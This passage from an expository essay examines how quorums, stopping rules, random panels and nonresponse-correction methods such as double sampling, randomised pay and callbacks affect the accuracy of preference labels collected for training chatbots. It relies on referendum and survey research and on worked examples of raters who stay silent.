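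To protect raters, the form can name the type of content before showing any of it, and let them decline either then or after they have started reading. The developer needs to store only the comparison, the type of content and the point at which the rater stopped, and can keep these apart from the rater's name and performance record. Replacements should have agreed to see such material. But people who agree to read graphic text may also mind it less, so their labels can't stand in for the missing ones. To keep the record accurate, the refusals should stay in the count even after replacements have supplied all the labels the developer asked for. In this example, a lead of 10 with 30 refusals is too small to show which account most of the 100 would have preferred.

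## Deciding when enough labels are in: quorums and their alternatives

A developer who collects labels on a comparison has to decide when to stop and declare a winner. One method is to fix the number of labels in advance, as Wang and colleagues did when they required three to five. Many countries set a similar minimum for referendums, and economists have studied how it changes who votes and which side wins.

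### How opponents can win by staying home

In a referendum, a quorum protects the status quo, because a proposal that misses the minimum fails even if most voters backed it. *Approval vs. Participation Quorums* (Vorobyev, Valei and Matveenko, 2023) lists Italy, Poland and Portugal among the countries with a participation quorum of 50%. Denmark has an approval quorum for constitutional amendments, which requires at least 40% of the electorate to vote in favour.

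Suppose that of 1,000 people who can vote on a reform, 450 support it, 250 oppose it, and 300 don't care and won't vote. With a participation quorum of 50%, the reform passes by 450 to 250 if everyone with an opinion votes. If the opponents stay home, a tactic known as *quorum-busting*, turnout is only 45% and the reform fails.

An approval quorum of 40% would make the tactic useless, because the reform's 450 votes would be enough whatever its opponents did. But an approval quorum of 50% would defeat the reform even if nobody voted against it.

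Italy held a referendum in 2005 on stem-cell research and fertility treatment. About 88% of those who voted wanted to lift limits on research, but the proposal failed because only about a quarter of the electorate took part. Maniquet and Morelli (2013), in *Approval quorums dominate participation quorums*, call it the clearest Italian case of strategic abstention, since the Vatican and Catholic bishops had encouraged people not to vote.

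In Oregon, local property tax measures have needed a turnout of 50% since 1997. Herrera and Mattozzi (2010), in *Quorum and Turnout in Referenda*, cite a count of 1,117 such measures, of which 141 failed because of the quorum. Half of those would have passed if just enough extra people had turned out to reach the quorum and all had voted no.

Herrera and Mattozzi model a referendum as a contest between two campaigns that spend money to get their supporters to vote, without knowing exactly how many supporters they have. In their worked example, winning is worth 4 to each campaign, and nobody votes unless a campaign mobilises them:

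| Participation quorum | Spending by the status quo campaign | Spending by the reform campaign | Expected turnout | Chance that the reform passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 16% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 0 | 0.96 | 31% | 59% |
| 40% | 0 | 1.19 | 35% | 43% |
| Above 49% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

In one example, half the electorate would vote if there were no quorum, but a 40% quorum lowers expected turnout to 35%. Herrera and Mattozzi call this the *quorum paradox*. To avoid it here, an organiser who wants 40% turnout should set the quorum at only 12%.

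The quorum doesn't always help the status quo. With a 25% quorum, the status quo campaign stops mobilising its supporters in the hope of a low turnout, but the reform campaign often reaches the quorum alone and then faces no opposition.

### Which kind of quorum distorts the result less

Herrera and Mattozzi say that their analysis of participation quorums also applies to approval quorums. In a working-paper version, they made the stronger claim that the two always lead to the same equilibria. Under either kind, a campaign can save its money if it expects the reform to miss the quorum.

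Maniquet and Morelli reach a different conclusion because they model individual voters instead of campaigns. Under a participation quorum, an opponent's vote can help defeat the reform, but it can also lift turnout over the quorum and let the reform pass. If all the other opponents stay home, the remaining opponent's vote can only help the reform pass, so that opponent should stay home too. A boycott by every opponent is therefore always an equilibrium.

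The boycott can defeat a reform that the majority wants, as in the example with 450 supporters and 250 opponents. It can also backfire. Suppose the quorum is 40%, 420 people support the reform, and 480 oppose it. If the opponents stay home, the supporters reach the quorum alone and pass the reform by 420 to 0. Maniquet and Morelli consider this mistake most plausible when the number of supporters is just above the quorum.

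Under an approval quorum, a vote against the reform can never help it pass. If voting takes no effort, opponents have no reason to abstain, and Maniquet and Morelli conclude that organisers should prefer an approval quorum even if what they really care about is turnout.

Vorobyev and colleagues point out that this result depends heavily on the assumption that voting is no burden. In their model, voting is equally burdensome for every voter, and both kinds of quorum can produce the same equilibrium, in which no opponent votes. When opponents do vote, the two kinds give similar results. Vorobyev and colleagues still tend to favour an approval quorum of about half the voters, or no quorum at all.

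*What are the best quorum rules?* (Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg, 2019) compared the rules in a laboratory. The researchers put 216 students at the University of Heidelberg into groups of nine, randomly assigned each student to the status quo or to change in every round, and asked how much they would pay to vote. Students earned 425 points if their side won and 25 points just for voting, to represent a sense of duty. The participation quorum was four votes, and the approval quorum was three votes for change. Under a third rule, a *rejection quorum*, four votes against change were enough to defeat it.

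The researchers used the students' answers to calculate how often each side would win. The table gives the chance that the side with fewer supporters wins:

| Supporters of the status quo and of change | No quorum | Participation quorum | Approval quorum | Rejection quorum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 3 | 11% | 16% | 7% | 4% |
| 5 and 4 | 34% | 39% | 30% | 19% |
| 4 and 5 | 34% | 38% | 38% | 52% |
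| 3 and 6 | 11% | 22% | 15% | 20% |

The participation quorum made the wrong result more likely in all four cases, and it was the only rule that clearly increased boycotts. The approval quorum shifted every case towards the status quo by 4 points. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, without the 25 points for voting, both quorums reduced turnout, so the advantage of an approval quorum may depend on some people voting out of duty.

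Zwart (2010), in *Ensuring a Representative Referendum Outcome*, shows that a quorum set at the right level can make the result match the whole population's preference, but concludes that the required assumptions are unrealistic.

Kirneva and Nuñez propose replacing the quorum with a confirmation stage. With seven voters, the organiser would pick four at random after the vote and ask them one at a time whether they approve of the winner. The first yes confirms the winner, and if all four refuse, a lottery weighted by the votes decides the result. If the winner is the majority's choice, at most three voters oppose it, so at least one of any four will approve. The method relies on voters who care about the result and want to avoid the lottery, so it is a poor fit for paid raters.

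Quorum-busting is unlikely in preference labelling, because a developer can send a comparison with too few labels to more raters instead of letting one answer win by default. But when a developer asks users whether a new model should replace the current one, the current model may stay by default if the vote misses its quorum. If users know this rule, those who prefer the current model have less reason to abstain under an approval quorum than under a participation quorum.

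### A stopping rule based on lead, turnout and time

Under a fixed quorum, a vote of 50 to 0 and one of 26 to 24 count as equally complete. In *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules*, Bhatt, Gehrlein and Valkanova (2026) instead check whether the lead is large enough to stop whenever new votes arrive.

In this model, the electorate has a known, odd number of people, N. Each person prefers one of two options and can vote once, at a random time before a deadline. The organiser wants to choose the option that most of the N people prefer, including those who have not voted. A correct choice earns a reward, R, and each date spent waiting subtracts a smaller amount, κ.

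Before any votes arrive, the organiser treats every possible number of supporters from 0 to N as equally likely. After a votes for the leader and b votes against, the probability that the leader has the majority is

P = sum over m > N/2 of [C(m, a) × C(N − m, b)] / C(N + 1, a + b + 1)

Here m is the leader's true number of supporters, and C(m, a) is the number of ways to choose a group of size a from m people. The formula counts the ways each possible electorate could have produced the votes seen so far.

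With seven voters and a tally of 3 to 1, the leader has at least three supporters and at most six:

| True number of supporters | Ways to get a tally of 3 to 1 | Does the leader have the majority? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 × 4 = 4 | No |
| 4 | 4 × 3 = 12 | Yes |
| 5 | 10 × 2 = 20 | Yes |
| 6 | 20 × 1 = 20 | Yes |

The leader has the majority in 52 of the 56 ways, a probability of 13/14, or about 93%.

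Whether that is enough depends on when the remaining votes are likely to arrive. In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, the organiser expects one, one and five votes on three successive dates. A correct decision is worth 10 and each wait subtracts 0.5. Stopping at 3 to 1 is worth 10 × 13/14, or about 9.29. On the second date, waiting is worth 9.41, because the last date will probably bring all three missing votes. On the first date, waiting is worth only 9.20, because those votes are likely to take longer to arrive. So at 3 to 1 the organiser should stop on the first date but wait on the second.

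Bhatt and colleagues prove that the best rule is always to require a lead whose size depends on the number of votes so far and the date. The required lead is larger when a mistake is more harmful relative to delay, and smaller when fewer votes are still expected. It falls steadily over time if votes arrive at a constant or slowing rate, and at the deadline any lead is enough.

The exact lead requires a computer, but for large electorates they derive an approximation. Let d be the lead, s the number of votes so far, and ŝ the number expected by the deadline, which can't exceed N. The organiser stops when

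(d/s)² / (1/s − 1/ŝ) ≥ 2 log(R/κ) − 2 log log(R/κ)

The left-hand side compares the squared lead, as a share of the votes, with the uncertainty that further votes could remove. The right-hand side depends only on how harmful a mistake is relative to a day's delay.

In one of their examples, 497 people can vote over 28 days, about 159 votes should arrive at a steady rate, and a correct decision is worth 100,000 times as much as avoiding a day's delay. The right-hand side is then about 18.1, which gives these required leads:

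| Day | Votes so far | Lead needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 20 | 18 |
| 14 | 80 | 28 |
| 14 | 200 | 34 |
| 14 | 480 | 18 |
| 26 | 80 | 14 |

On day 14, the required lead at first grows with the number of votes, because a larger tally can drift further from an even split by chance. It shrinks again when few people are left who could overturn the result. By day 26, little more information will arrive, so a tally of 80 votes needs only half the lead it needed on day 14.

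Few organisers could estimate R/κ, so Bhatt and colleagues also restate the rule in terms of an error tolerance. The organiser chooses an acceptable risk of picking the minority's option, such as 2%, and the rule gives the lead needed to stay within that risk up to a chosen date.

### When the absent voters are all opponents

In the seven-voter example, the leader loses the full vote only if all three absent people are opponents. Under the model's assumptions, the chance of that is 2/6 × 3/7 × 4/8, or 1/14, so the leader's chance of winning is 13/14. This figure holds only if when people vote is unrelated to their preference.

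Now suppose every supporter has already voted. The three absent people are all opponents, so the leader would lose 3 to 4 if everyone voted. The tally is still 3 to 1, and four of seven people have voted, so the result meets a participation quorum of one half. The formula still gives 93%, but the true probability that the leader has the majority is zero.

A less extreme difference also lowers the leader's probability a lot. If 80% of supporters and 40% of opponents have voted by this point, the same calculation puts it at only about 64%. An organiser who sees a count of 3 to 1 can't tell which of these situations applies.

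The main limit of any quorum is that it doesn't measure what the absent voters prefer. It measures how many people took part, and a more refined version measures how strongly they agreed. Without an assumption about the absent voters, the worst-case bounds still apply, so the leader needs four of the seven votes to be sure of the majority.

### The Polkadot test

Bhatt and colleagues tested their rule on Polkadot, a blockchain network whose members vote on spending and software changes. They replayed the votes from 933 referendums, using the earlier half to set the rule and the later half to test it.

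With a tolerance of 2%, the rule's decision differed from the final majority in 1.7% of the later referendums, or about eight of them. The rule saved a median of 15 days compared with Polkadot's existing rule, under which the typical referendum lasted the full 28 days. The new rule typically stopped on about day 11, after 60% of the eventual voters had voted.

At a tolerance of 10%, the rule saved 22 days but gave a different decision in 11.6% of cases. At 1%, it saved 11.5 days and the decision differed in 1.3% of cases. The rule slightly exceeded its tolerance in some tests, but it adapted well to new referendums.

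These errors are measured against the final tally of the accounts that voted, because nobody knows what the others preferred. Bhatt and colleagues also took the size of the electorate, N, from turnout. They set it at 496, the largest number of accounts that voted in any referendum in the earlier half, when the average was 159. If opponents of spending proposals seldom vote on Polkadot, the early and final tallies would show the same wrong winner, and the test would count no error.

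Early voters did not fully represent later ones either. To keep errors within 2% in the earlier half, Bhatt and colleagues had to set the required lead high enough for the guarantee to last until about day 23, when 96% of the expected votes were in. A developer without past data on complete votes couldn't make that adjustment.

Deciding whose preferences count had a much larger effect than stopping early. Polkadot gives more weight to people who hold more of its currency, and the weighted result differed from the majority of voting accounts in about 17% of referendums.

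### Label minimums, agreement thresholds and early stopping

Requiring at least five labels per comparison is a participation quorum. Requiring at least three labels for the winner is an approval quorum, and requiring two-thirds of raters to agree is an agreement threshold, or supermajority.

If the labels come from a random sample of a large population, the formula of Bhatt and colleagues gives the probability that the leading answer is the population majority:

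| Labels for the leading answer and the other | Probability that the leader is the population majority |
|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 69% |
| 3 and 0 | 94% |
| 3 and 2 | 66% |
| 4 and 1 | 89% |
| 5 and 0 | 98% |

Three labels that agree are much better evidence than five that split 3 to 2, so a minimum number of labels is a poor guide on its own. These probabilities assume that every split of the population is equally likely. They are all too high if most comparisons are close, as they might be between two similar models.

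Early stopping can save money without changing the majority. If a developer plans to collect five labels and the first three agree, the other two can't change the result. With a population split of 60% to 40%, the first three labels agree on 28% of comparisons.

Stopping rules become risky when the two sides respond at different rates. In the parking-fine example, with response rates of 40% for A's supporters and 75% for B's, about 56% of the labels that arrive are for B. Suppose the developer has a large pool of such raters and keeps collecting labels until one answer leads by a set number:

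| Lead at which the developer stops | Chance that A wins if everyone responds | Chance that A wins at the unequal response rates |
|---|---|---|
| 3 labels | 77% | 34% |
| 5 labels | 88% | 25% |
| 10 labels | 98% | 10% |

At the unequal response rates, a stricter rule makes the wrong answer more likely to win, just as adding raters does.

Agreement thresholds have the same weakness. If the developer takes the majority of three labels on every comparison like this one, A wins 42% of the time at the unequal rates. If the developer keeps only the comparisons where all three raters agree, A wins 34% of them. The filtered dataset would look more reliable because its raters never disagree, but the wrong answer would win a larger share of the comparisons.

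Early stopping can also exclude slow raters. If second-language readers take longer over the two parking-fine answers, a developer who closes the comparison as soon as enough labels arrive will miss some who would have answered. The data will contain no record of them unless the developer logs unfinished tasks, because they didn't skip or decline.

Setting the minimum in terms of people is safer. The developer draws 20 raters at random, offers the comparison to all of them, and waits until each has answered, skipped or run out of time. If 12 choose A, 5 choose B and 3 give no preference, A's lead of 7 is larger than the 3 missing preferences, so A has the majority among those 20. If 7 choose A, 9 choose B and 4 give no preference, the missing preferences could reverse B's lead of 2, even though the 16 labels are more than three times the five that Wang and colleagues allowed for.

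As with refusals to read distressing material, the four silent raters should stay in the count even if the developer replaces them.

Setting the minimum in terms of people takes more effort, and many comparisons will remain undecided. The developer can treat these as null, as Flater does with a failed quorum, instead of counting them as ties. It can also save the extra effort for the comparisons that matter most, such as those used to decide whether to release a model, and accept more doubt about a single comparison among thousands used for training. But if the same raters are missing throughout the training data, the errors will not cancel out.

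### Small random panels

Meir suggests avoiding low turnout by asking only a few randomly chosen people to vote. Each of them has a real influence on the result, so they are unlikely to abstain. If 60% of the population prefers A, a panel of three picks B about 35% of the time. The risk falls to 25% with 11 people, 15% with 25 and 2% with 101. Close majorities need larger panels. With a 55% majority for A, a panel of 101 still picks B about 16% of the time.

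In the parking-fine example, even a panel of three does better than the 54 labels from people who chose to respond. The panel picks A 65% of the time, while most of the 54 labels are for B.

The advantage depends on all three people answering, because drawing people at random determines only who gets the question. If they skip at the same unequal rates as before, and the developer replaces those who skip until three people have answered, the panel picks B 58% of the time.

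Meir's reasoning about influence applies less strongly to paid raters, who seldom know how much their label counts. A developer could tell them, but adequate pay and enough time are probably better ways to get an answer from everyone. Both are much easier to provide for 25 people than for 1,000, which may be the best argument for small labelling panels.

Meir also warns that people who know they won't have a vote may stop informing themselves about public questions. This objection is serious in a democracy, but it matters less when raters choose between two chatbot answers, because they can read both on the spot.

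### A second round for close results

Meir also describes preliminary work with Ganesh Ghalme on holding a second round when the first is nearly tied. People who see a close result should realise that their votes matter more than they thought, and more of them should vote. If the first round has a wide margin, the organiser can declare the winner, because the minority's option is very unlikely to lead by that much.

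That last step isn't always safe. In Ghalme and Meir's equilibrium model, most of the people who always vote can belong to the minority. If only those people voted in the earlier 1,000-person example, B would win the first round by 400 to 100, even though 60% of the population prefers A. The organiser would then not hold a second round.

When the rule is used for labelling, raters also need a different reason to respond in the second round. Those who don't see the tally won't know that the first round was close. Showing it to them might increase participation, but it could also lead some to copy the leading answer. A developer could instead give the raters who were silent in the first round more time or an easier format in the second. Asking for more volunteers under the same conditions would mostly repeat the first result.

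In *Repeat Voting*, Hart (2017) proposes holding every vote in two rounds, however close the first result is. Everyone can vote in both rounds, the organiser publishes the first result before the second round, and votes from both rounds count towards the total. Hart argues that this may increase participation and make the result more representative.

Adding the rounds together gives people who vote twice double the weight of people who vote once. Suppose the parking-fine comparison goes to a second round, and the 24 raters who chose A and the 30 who chose B all vote again. If no more of B's supporters vote, A needs 13 more of its supporters to vote in order to win by 61 to 60. If each person counted only once, seven would be enough. Keeping one label per person is better when the labels already overrepresent the most willing raters.

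### Assessment voting and random cohorts

Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada (2016), in *Assessment Voting in Large Electorates*, describe a vote with two rounds. A randomly chosen group votes first and receives a payment that covers the cost of voting. The organiser publishes the result, and everyone else can then vote or abstain. The votes from both rounds count equally.

If the first group is large enough, its result probably matches the population majority, and the lead is too large for anyone else to expect their vote to change it. Gersbach and colleagues prove that, with a probability as close to 1 as the organiser likes, everyone in the first group votes, nobody votes in the second round and the majority's option wins.

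The required size of the first group depends on the majority's lead and the cost of voting, but not on the size of the population. If the majority leads by 15 points and voting costs a tenth of what winning is worth to a voter, 668 people are enough for 99% certainty. A 5-point lead requires 4,858 people at the same voting cost. If voting costs a hundredth of what winning is worth, a 5-point lead requires 45,769, because more people would then find it worth trying to overturn the first result.

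The scheme works less well when many people vote regardless of the tally. In the example with 1,000 people, a first group of 100 would favour A by about 60 to 40. The 900 people in the second round would include about 90 A supporters and 360 B supporters who always vote, and B would win by 400 to 150. Gersbach and colleagues acknowledge that their result requires the number of people who always vote to be small compared with the first group.

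A developer who pays a random group to label a comparison has already done the useful part of this scheme. Opening the comparison to volunteers afterwards could bring back the bias that the random group avoided. If the developer also wants volunteers' labels, storing them separately is better than adding them to the total.

Bhatt and colleagues also suggest opening the vote to one randomly chosen cohort after another. The voting order is then unrelated to the cohorts' preferences, which gives the stopping rule a better basis. This is difficult to organise in a national referendum but simple in labelling, where the developer already decides who receives each task.

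Cohorts remove only the bias that comes from who gets the question first. Suppose the developer divides the 100 raters in the parking-fine example into five random cohorts of 20. On average, each cohort contains 12 people who prefer A and 8 who prefer B, and returns about 5 labels for A and 6 for B. After all five cohorts, the record still has 24 labels for A and 30 for B.

The first cohort gives the developer an early warning, because only about 11 of its 20 people return labels. A lead of one label can't settle the comparison when nine preferences are missing, and asking the other 80 raters in the same way is unlikely to help. Before offering the comparison to the next cohort, the developer can shorten the task, allow more time or ask the nine silent raters why they didn't answer.

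## Finding out what the silent raters prefer

A developer can't question silent raters without knowing who they are, and many labelling files contain no trace of them.

### What to log

The remedy is to keep a row for every invitation and for every comparison that the software shows, whether or not a label follows.

| What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Every invitation and reminder, with its time and any payment offered | Response rates among the people invited, and comparisons of labels before and after a reminder |
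| A code for each rater, with their contractor and team | Finding raters who skip often, and contacting silent ones again |
| Every comparison shown, including those a rater abandons | Counting the missing preferences |
| Which answer came first, the wording of the question, and the comparison's place in the session | Separating preferences from habit and tiredness |
| The label, tie or skip, with the reason for a skip | Estimating how many abstentions could hide a preference |
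| When the rater opened and left the comparison | Spotting rushed labels |

*Correcting Nonresponse Bias Using Panel Data on Data Requests and Responses* (Harris, Eckhardt and Goldfarb, 2024) recommends storing the outcome of each request instead of only a person's final status. If a rater ignores two invitations and answers the third, the record then shows that the label took three invitations to get.

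The rater's team matters because people who work under the same conditions may lean the same way. Nobody has measured how strongly labels from the same team are correlated, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an illustration with 1,000 raters in teams of 200 and a correlation of 0.1. Labels from those raters would be only about as informative as labels from 48 independent raters.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk designed their framework, published in September 2026, to detect the effects of stress on labels. They report that preference datasets usually omit what raters saw earlier, how long they had been working, and what breaks and support they had. An analyst can estimate some of this, such as session length from the gaps between timestamps.

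The framework also includes five predictions, a plan for auditing chatbot answers and a pilot study, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report no results for any of them. The pilot would only check whether their measures of emotional style work on three versions of one open model. Their prediction about raters is that longer exposure to distressing content makes them favour validating answers, but testing this requires records that outsiders don't have.

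### Comparing the people who did respond

If there is a log, the easiest check is to compare response rates across groups of raters and types of comparison. In the parking-fine example, this would show that 30% of second-language readers responded, compared with 90% of native readers. A gap like that is a good reason to investigate, though it doesn't prove that abstention depends on preference within each group.

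Equal response rates are not much reassurance either. Suppose that among the 1,000 raters from the earlier calculations, men and women both prefer A by 60 to 40. Both sexes then respond at 62%, so comparing their rates reveals no problem, even though B wins the recorded vote when most raters prefer A.

*Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result from a Norwegian survey during the 2020 lockdown. It compares people who would take part for nothing with those who would do so only for a larger reward. The two groups did not differ detectably in age, sex, immigrant status or schooling, but an estimated 32% of the second group had been furloughed or become unemployed, compared with 3% of the first.

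Another check compares early responders with late ones, on the theory that people who need a reminder resemble those who never answer. Suppose the 620 labels arrived like this:

| Raters | Prefer A | Prefer B | Share preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the first request | 150 | 200 | 43% |
| Answered after a reminder | 150 | 120 | 56% |
| Never answered | 300 | 80 | 79% |

The developer sees only the first two rows. The rising share for A correctly suggests that A's supporters are more reluctant to respond. But if the developer assumes that the silent raters are like the late ones, A wins by only 511 to 489, when the true result is 600 to 400.

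Real late responders can be an even worse guide to people who never respond. Li, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data*, analysed a postal survey about the 2020 US presidential election. Turnout was 87.9% among people who answered the first mailing and 81.9% among those who answered a later one. Using the official figures, they estimated that it was 42.4% among people who never answered. Treating these people like the late responders lowered the overall turnout estimate only from 86.2% to 84.2%, while the official figure was 66.4%.

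Early and late responders can also agree while the silent raters differ from both. If the 300 silent supporters of A never open long texts, a reminder won't get them to respond, and the labels could split 48 to 52 both before and after it.

### Asking a random sample of the silent raters

A more reliable method is to choose some of the silent raters at random and try hard to get an answer from each of them. Statisticians call this *double sampling*. Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed it in 1946 as a way to combine cheap postal questionnaires with expensive interviews. Their article is reprinted in part as Hansen and Hurwitz (2004), *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys*. *Sample Designs and Estimators for Multimode Surveys with Face-to-Face Data Collection* (2023) describes their original case, in which shops received a questionnaire by post and interviewers visited a sample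 of those that didn't reply.

In the running example, the developer has 300 labels for A, 320 for B, and 380 silent raters. The developer asks 95 of the silent raters, chosen at random, and all of them answer, 75 for A and 20 for B. Each of the 95 represents four silent raters, so the estimate for all 380 is 300 for A and 80 for B. Adding the original labels gives 600 for A and 400 for B, so A is the population majority.

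The estimate in this example matches the true split exactly, but it would normally vary a little depending on which 95 were drawn, with a 95% interval from about 57% to 63% for A. It is about as accurate as a random sample of 560 of the 1,000 raters in which everyone responded, whereas the original labels alone are about as accurate as such a sample of 18. If the developer only needs to know the winner, a sample of just 20 silent raters would point to A more than 99% of the time.

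All of this assumes that everyone in the follow-up answers, which *A note on the optimum allocation of resources* (2023) warns is hard to achieve. Suppose only 38 of the 95 reply, 22 for A and 16 for B. If the other 57 have similar preferences, each reply stands for ten silent raters and A wins by 520 to 480. But if the replies had split 19 to 19, the estimate would have been 510 to 490 for B.

If all 57 raters who refused prefer B, A has 388 supporters, and if they all prefer A, it has 616. These worst-case bounds are narrower than the original 300 to 680, but either option could still have the majority. Ignoring sampling error, A is certain to have a majority if at least 51 of the 95 sampled raters choose it, whatever the others prefer.

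A reply rate of about 40% is realistic. Smith (2006), in *The Subsampling of Nonrespondents on the 2004 General Social Survey*, reports that rate for the follow-up stages of two American surveys, one of which had changed its payments and used its most productive interviewers. The General Social Survey did somewhat better, with 650 more interviews from about 1,230 cases. After ten weeks, its staff dropped half of the people they were still trying to reach and concentrated on the rest for another ten weeks. The people interviewed in this second stage were more likely than those interviewed earlier to live in large cities, work full-time and have high incomes, so the extra effort reached a different group.

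Much higher response rates are possible with enough effort. Smith describes two US Census Bureau surveys from 2000 and 2001 that combined post, telephone and visits to a sample of the remaining households, and reached a weighted response rate of 95.9%. Labelling projects can offer raters more time, better pay and a personal message, though few could visit them at home. They should keep the question and the two answers the same, since shortening an answer might change which one raters prefer.

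### Taking away the skip button for half the raters

A developer can also test the effect of skipping by letting a random half of the raters skip without penalty and making the others choose. Suppose each half has 1,000 people. The half that can skip gives 300 labels for A, 320 for B and 380 skips, and the forced half gives 600 for A and 400 for B. The two halves should have nearly the same preferences, so forcing a choice appears to have added 300 labels for A and 80 for B. About 79% of the raters who skipped would presumably have chosen A if they had been forced to choose.

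That tells the developer what they would have clicked, which may not be what they prefer. Perhaps 300 of them do like A better, or perhaps most have no preference and click A because it's shorter and they have finished reading it. The result is 600 to 400 in either case.

Careless answers can also hide a difference. If the 380 forced raters pick at random, they add about 190 labels to each side, bringing the totals to about 490 and 510. That looks much like the result with skips, even if 300 of those raters would have preferred A after reading carefully. Similar majorities in the two halves therefore don't show that skipping is harmless.

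Repeating items, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend, can help separate preferences from guesses, especially if the repeat uses different wording or swaps the positions of the two answers. Repeats can't distinguish a habit of choosing the shorter text from a real preference for short answers, because both would produce consistent choices.

Asking raters to confirm their choice is a weaker test. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's choices between unfamiliar texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. This suggests that a rater could approve a label they never gave, although failing to notice a swap doesn't prove that someone had no preference. The problem also affects choices that raters weren't forced to make.

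A better design lets everyone skip and then asks a random half of the skippers which answer they would choose if they had to. The developer can then store those labels separately and test how stable they are, which isn't possible under plain forced choice because nobody knows which labels came from people who wanted to skip. Under either design, the developer has to count raters who quit when they can't skip, or forced choice will seem to produce full participation when it doesn't.

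### Paying or reminding some raters at random

A developer can test whether abstention is related to preference, without forcing anyone to answer, by paying some randomly chosen raters more. The better-paid raters and the rest should have the same preferences on average, but more of the better-paid raters will respond. If the two groups' recorded preferences then differ by more than chance would explain, response must be related to preference.

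Suppose 1,000 raters get the usual offer and return 300 labels for A and 320 for B. Another 1,000 get the higher offer and return 400 for A and 340 for B. The share of A among the extra responders is

(labels for A per person at higher pay − labels for A per person at usual pay) / (response rate at higher pay − response rate at usual pay)

which is (0.40 − 0.30) / (0.74 − 0.62), or 83%. Chance alone would produce a gap this large between the two recorded shares about 4% of the time. A smaller effect would require more raters, or results from many similar comparisons pooled together.

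The calculation assumes that anyone who responds at the usual rate of pay would also respond at the higher one, and that payment changes whether people answer but not what they answer. Someone who rushes through the task for the money would violate the second assumption. *Causal analysis of ordinal treatments and binary outcomes under truncation by death* (2015) describes the effect of payment on the quality of survey answers as controversial. A developer could try both pay rates on a task that nearly everyone completes anyway. If the majorities still differ, payment is probably changing the answers.

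Even if both assumptions hold, the developer learns what the extra responders prefer, but not what the 260 people in the better-paid group who remain silent prefer. The Norwegian survey shows that a guess about the remaining people can be badly wrong. Statistics Norway invited a random sample of adults, most of them online, and randomly varied their chance of winning a prepaid card worth about $110. About 46% took part when offered no reward, and 52% did when offered a 7% or 10% chance of winning. Among participants, 7.5% of the group offered no reward and 10.4% of the best-rewarded group said they had applied for unemployment benefits, so the test detected a bias.

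The researchers could also look up the earnings and employment of everyone invited, because Norway keeps official records of both. Before the lockdown, unpaid participants had earned 18% more than the population average, and the best-rewarded participants had earned 30% more. The reward raised the response rate but made the estimate of earnings less accurate.

Dutz and colleagues explain this by distinguishing people who saw the invitation and declined from people who never saw it. Rewards attracted people who had declined, while reminders reached people who hadn't seen the invitation. These two groups differed from the participants in opposite directions, which a method that ranks everyone from most to least willing can't represent. Dutz and colleagues got closer to the true figures with a model that included both groups. Using random rewards without such a model, they could conclude only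 that between 34% and 83% of people had jobs before the lockdown, when the true figure was 57%. For preference labels, researchers can at least use the log to separate raters who opened a comparison from those who never saw it.

An experiment at Airbnb is a closer match to a chatbot's feedback button. In *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, Fradkin and Holtz (2022) studied guests who had not reviewed their stay after about eight days, at properties with no reviews. Some guests got only a reminder, and others were also offered a $25 coupon for a review. The coupon raised the review rate from 24% to 37% and lowered the average rating from 4.48 stars to 4.41.

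The extra reviewers differed from the others by more than that small drop suggests. By the same calculation as above, about 49% of the extra reviews had five stars, compared with 63% of those that guests wrote without a coupon. The share with three stars was 11% rather than 6%, and the share with one or two stars was nearly the same. The guests who had been silent were therefore more likely to have middling opinions. However, Fradkin and Holtz also found that, among reviews with the same number of stars, the paid ones followed worse stays. Either the coupon made guests more generous or it attracted generous guests, and the first would violate the assumption about payment.

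Reminders can serve the same purpose as payment, and usually cost less. Harris and colleagues show that the reminders don't have to be random if the developer has logged every request. Their method compares the labels collected before and after each request. It assumes that people's preferences and willingness to respond stay stable over time, that a reminder doesn't change anyone's answer, and that late answers are as accurate as early ones. They tested it on artificial data built to resemble the Norwegian survey, and its 95% intervals contained the true average for five of six measures.

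Li and colleagues make a different assumption, which we can illustrate with the earlier table of early and late labels. Suppose that preferring A divides a rater's odds of answering by the same factor, k, at the first request and at the reminder. The odds of preferring A are then k × 150/200 among the 650 people who didn't answer the first request, and k × 150/120 among the 380 who never answered. The first group must contain 150 more supporters of A than the second, because 150 labels for A arrived after the reminder. Only k = 3 fits, which gives 450 supporters of A in the first group and 300 in the second. In total, 600 raters again prefer A and 400 prefer B.

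In the election survey, this method, combined with census data, estimated turnout at 66.5%, almost exactly the official figure. But the 95% interval ran from 54.8% to 78.1%, and an interval that wide would seldom show which of two answers has the majority. Another version of the method gave 61.1%. The survey's own data can't be used to test whether k stayed the same.

### Choosing a check

| Check | Main cost | Where it is practical |
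|---|---|---|
| Response rates by group, early against late labels | An analyst's time, if the log exists | Any dataset with the necessary fields |
| Random follow-up of silent raters | Better pay and repeated contact for a small sample | Live projects, and products that can contact their users |
| Forced choice against a free skip | Few extra labels, but some are guesses | Live projects |
| Random payment | Paying people who would have answered anyway, and a large sample | Live projects and feedback buttons |
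| Random reminders | Little money, but some annoyance | Live projects and feedback buttons |

Nobody can contact the original raters of a closed dataset, so an analyst can run only the weak checks on the existing data, and these require timestamps, rater codes or a count of the people asked. The analyst can also pay new raters to judge a random sample of the comparisons. Their answers can show that the original record is unusual, but the new raters may not share the silent raters' preferences.

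A live labelling project can afford the random follow-up. At 50 cents a label, the price in Ghafouri and colleagues' example budget, the 620 original labels cost $310. Paying each of the 95 silent raters ten times as much adds $475. That is too much to spend on every comparison in a training set, but the developer can draw one follow-up sample from all the skips in the project and check whether the raters who skipped favour, say, shorter answers. Individual follow-ups make more sense for comparisons used to decide whether to release a model.

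It is easy to find a large enough sample for a payment experiment on a feedback button, but the experiment can be expensive. Fradkin and Holtz guess that Airbnb's coupons cost around $250,000, or about $6 for each extra review. Nearly everyone may also stay silent despite rewards and reminders. In the e-mail survey described in *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), the strongest combination of the two raised the response rate from 1.9% to only about 4.5%.

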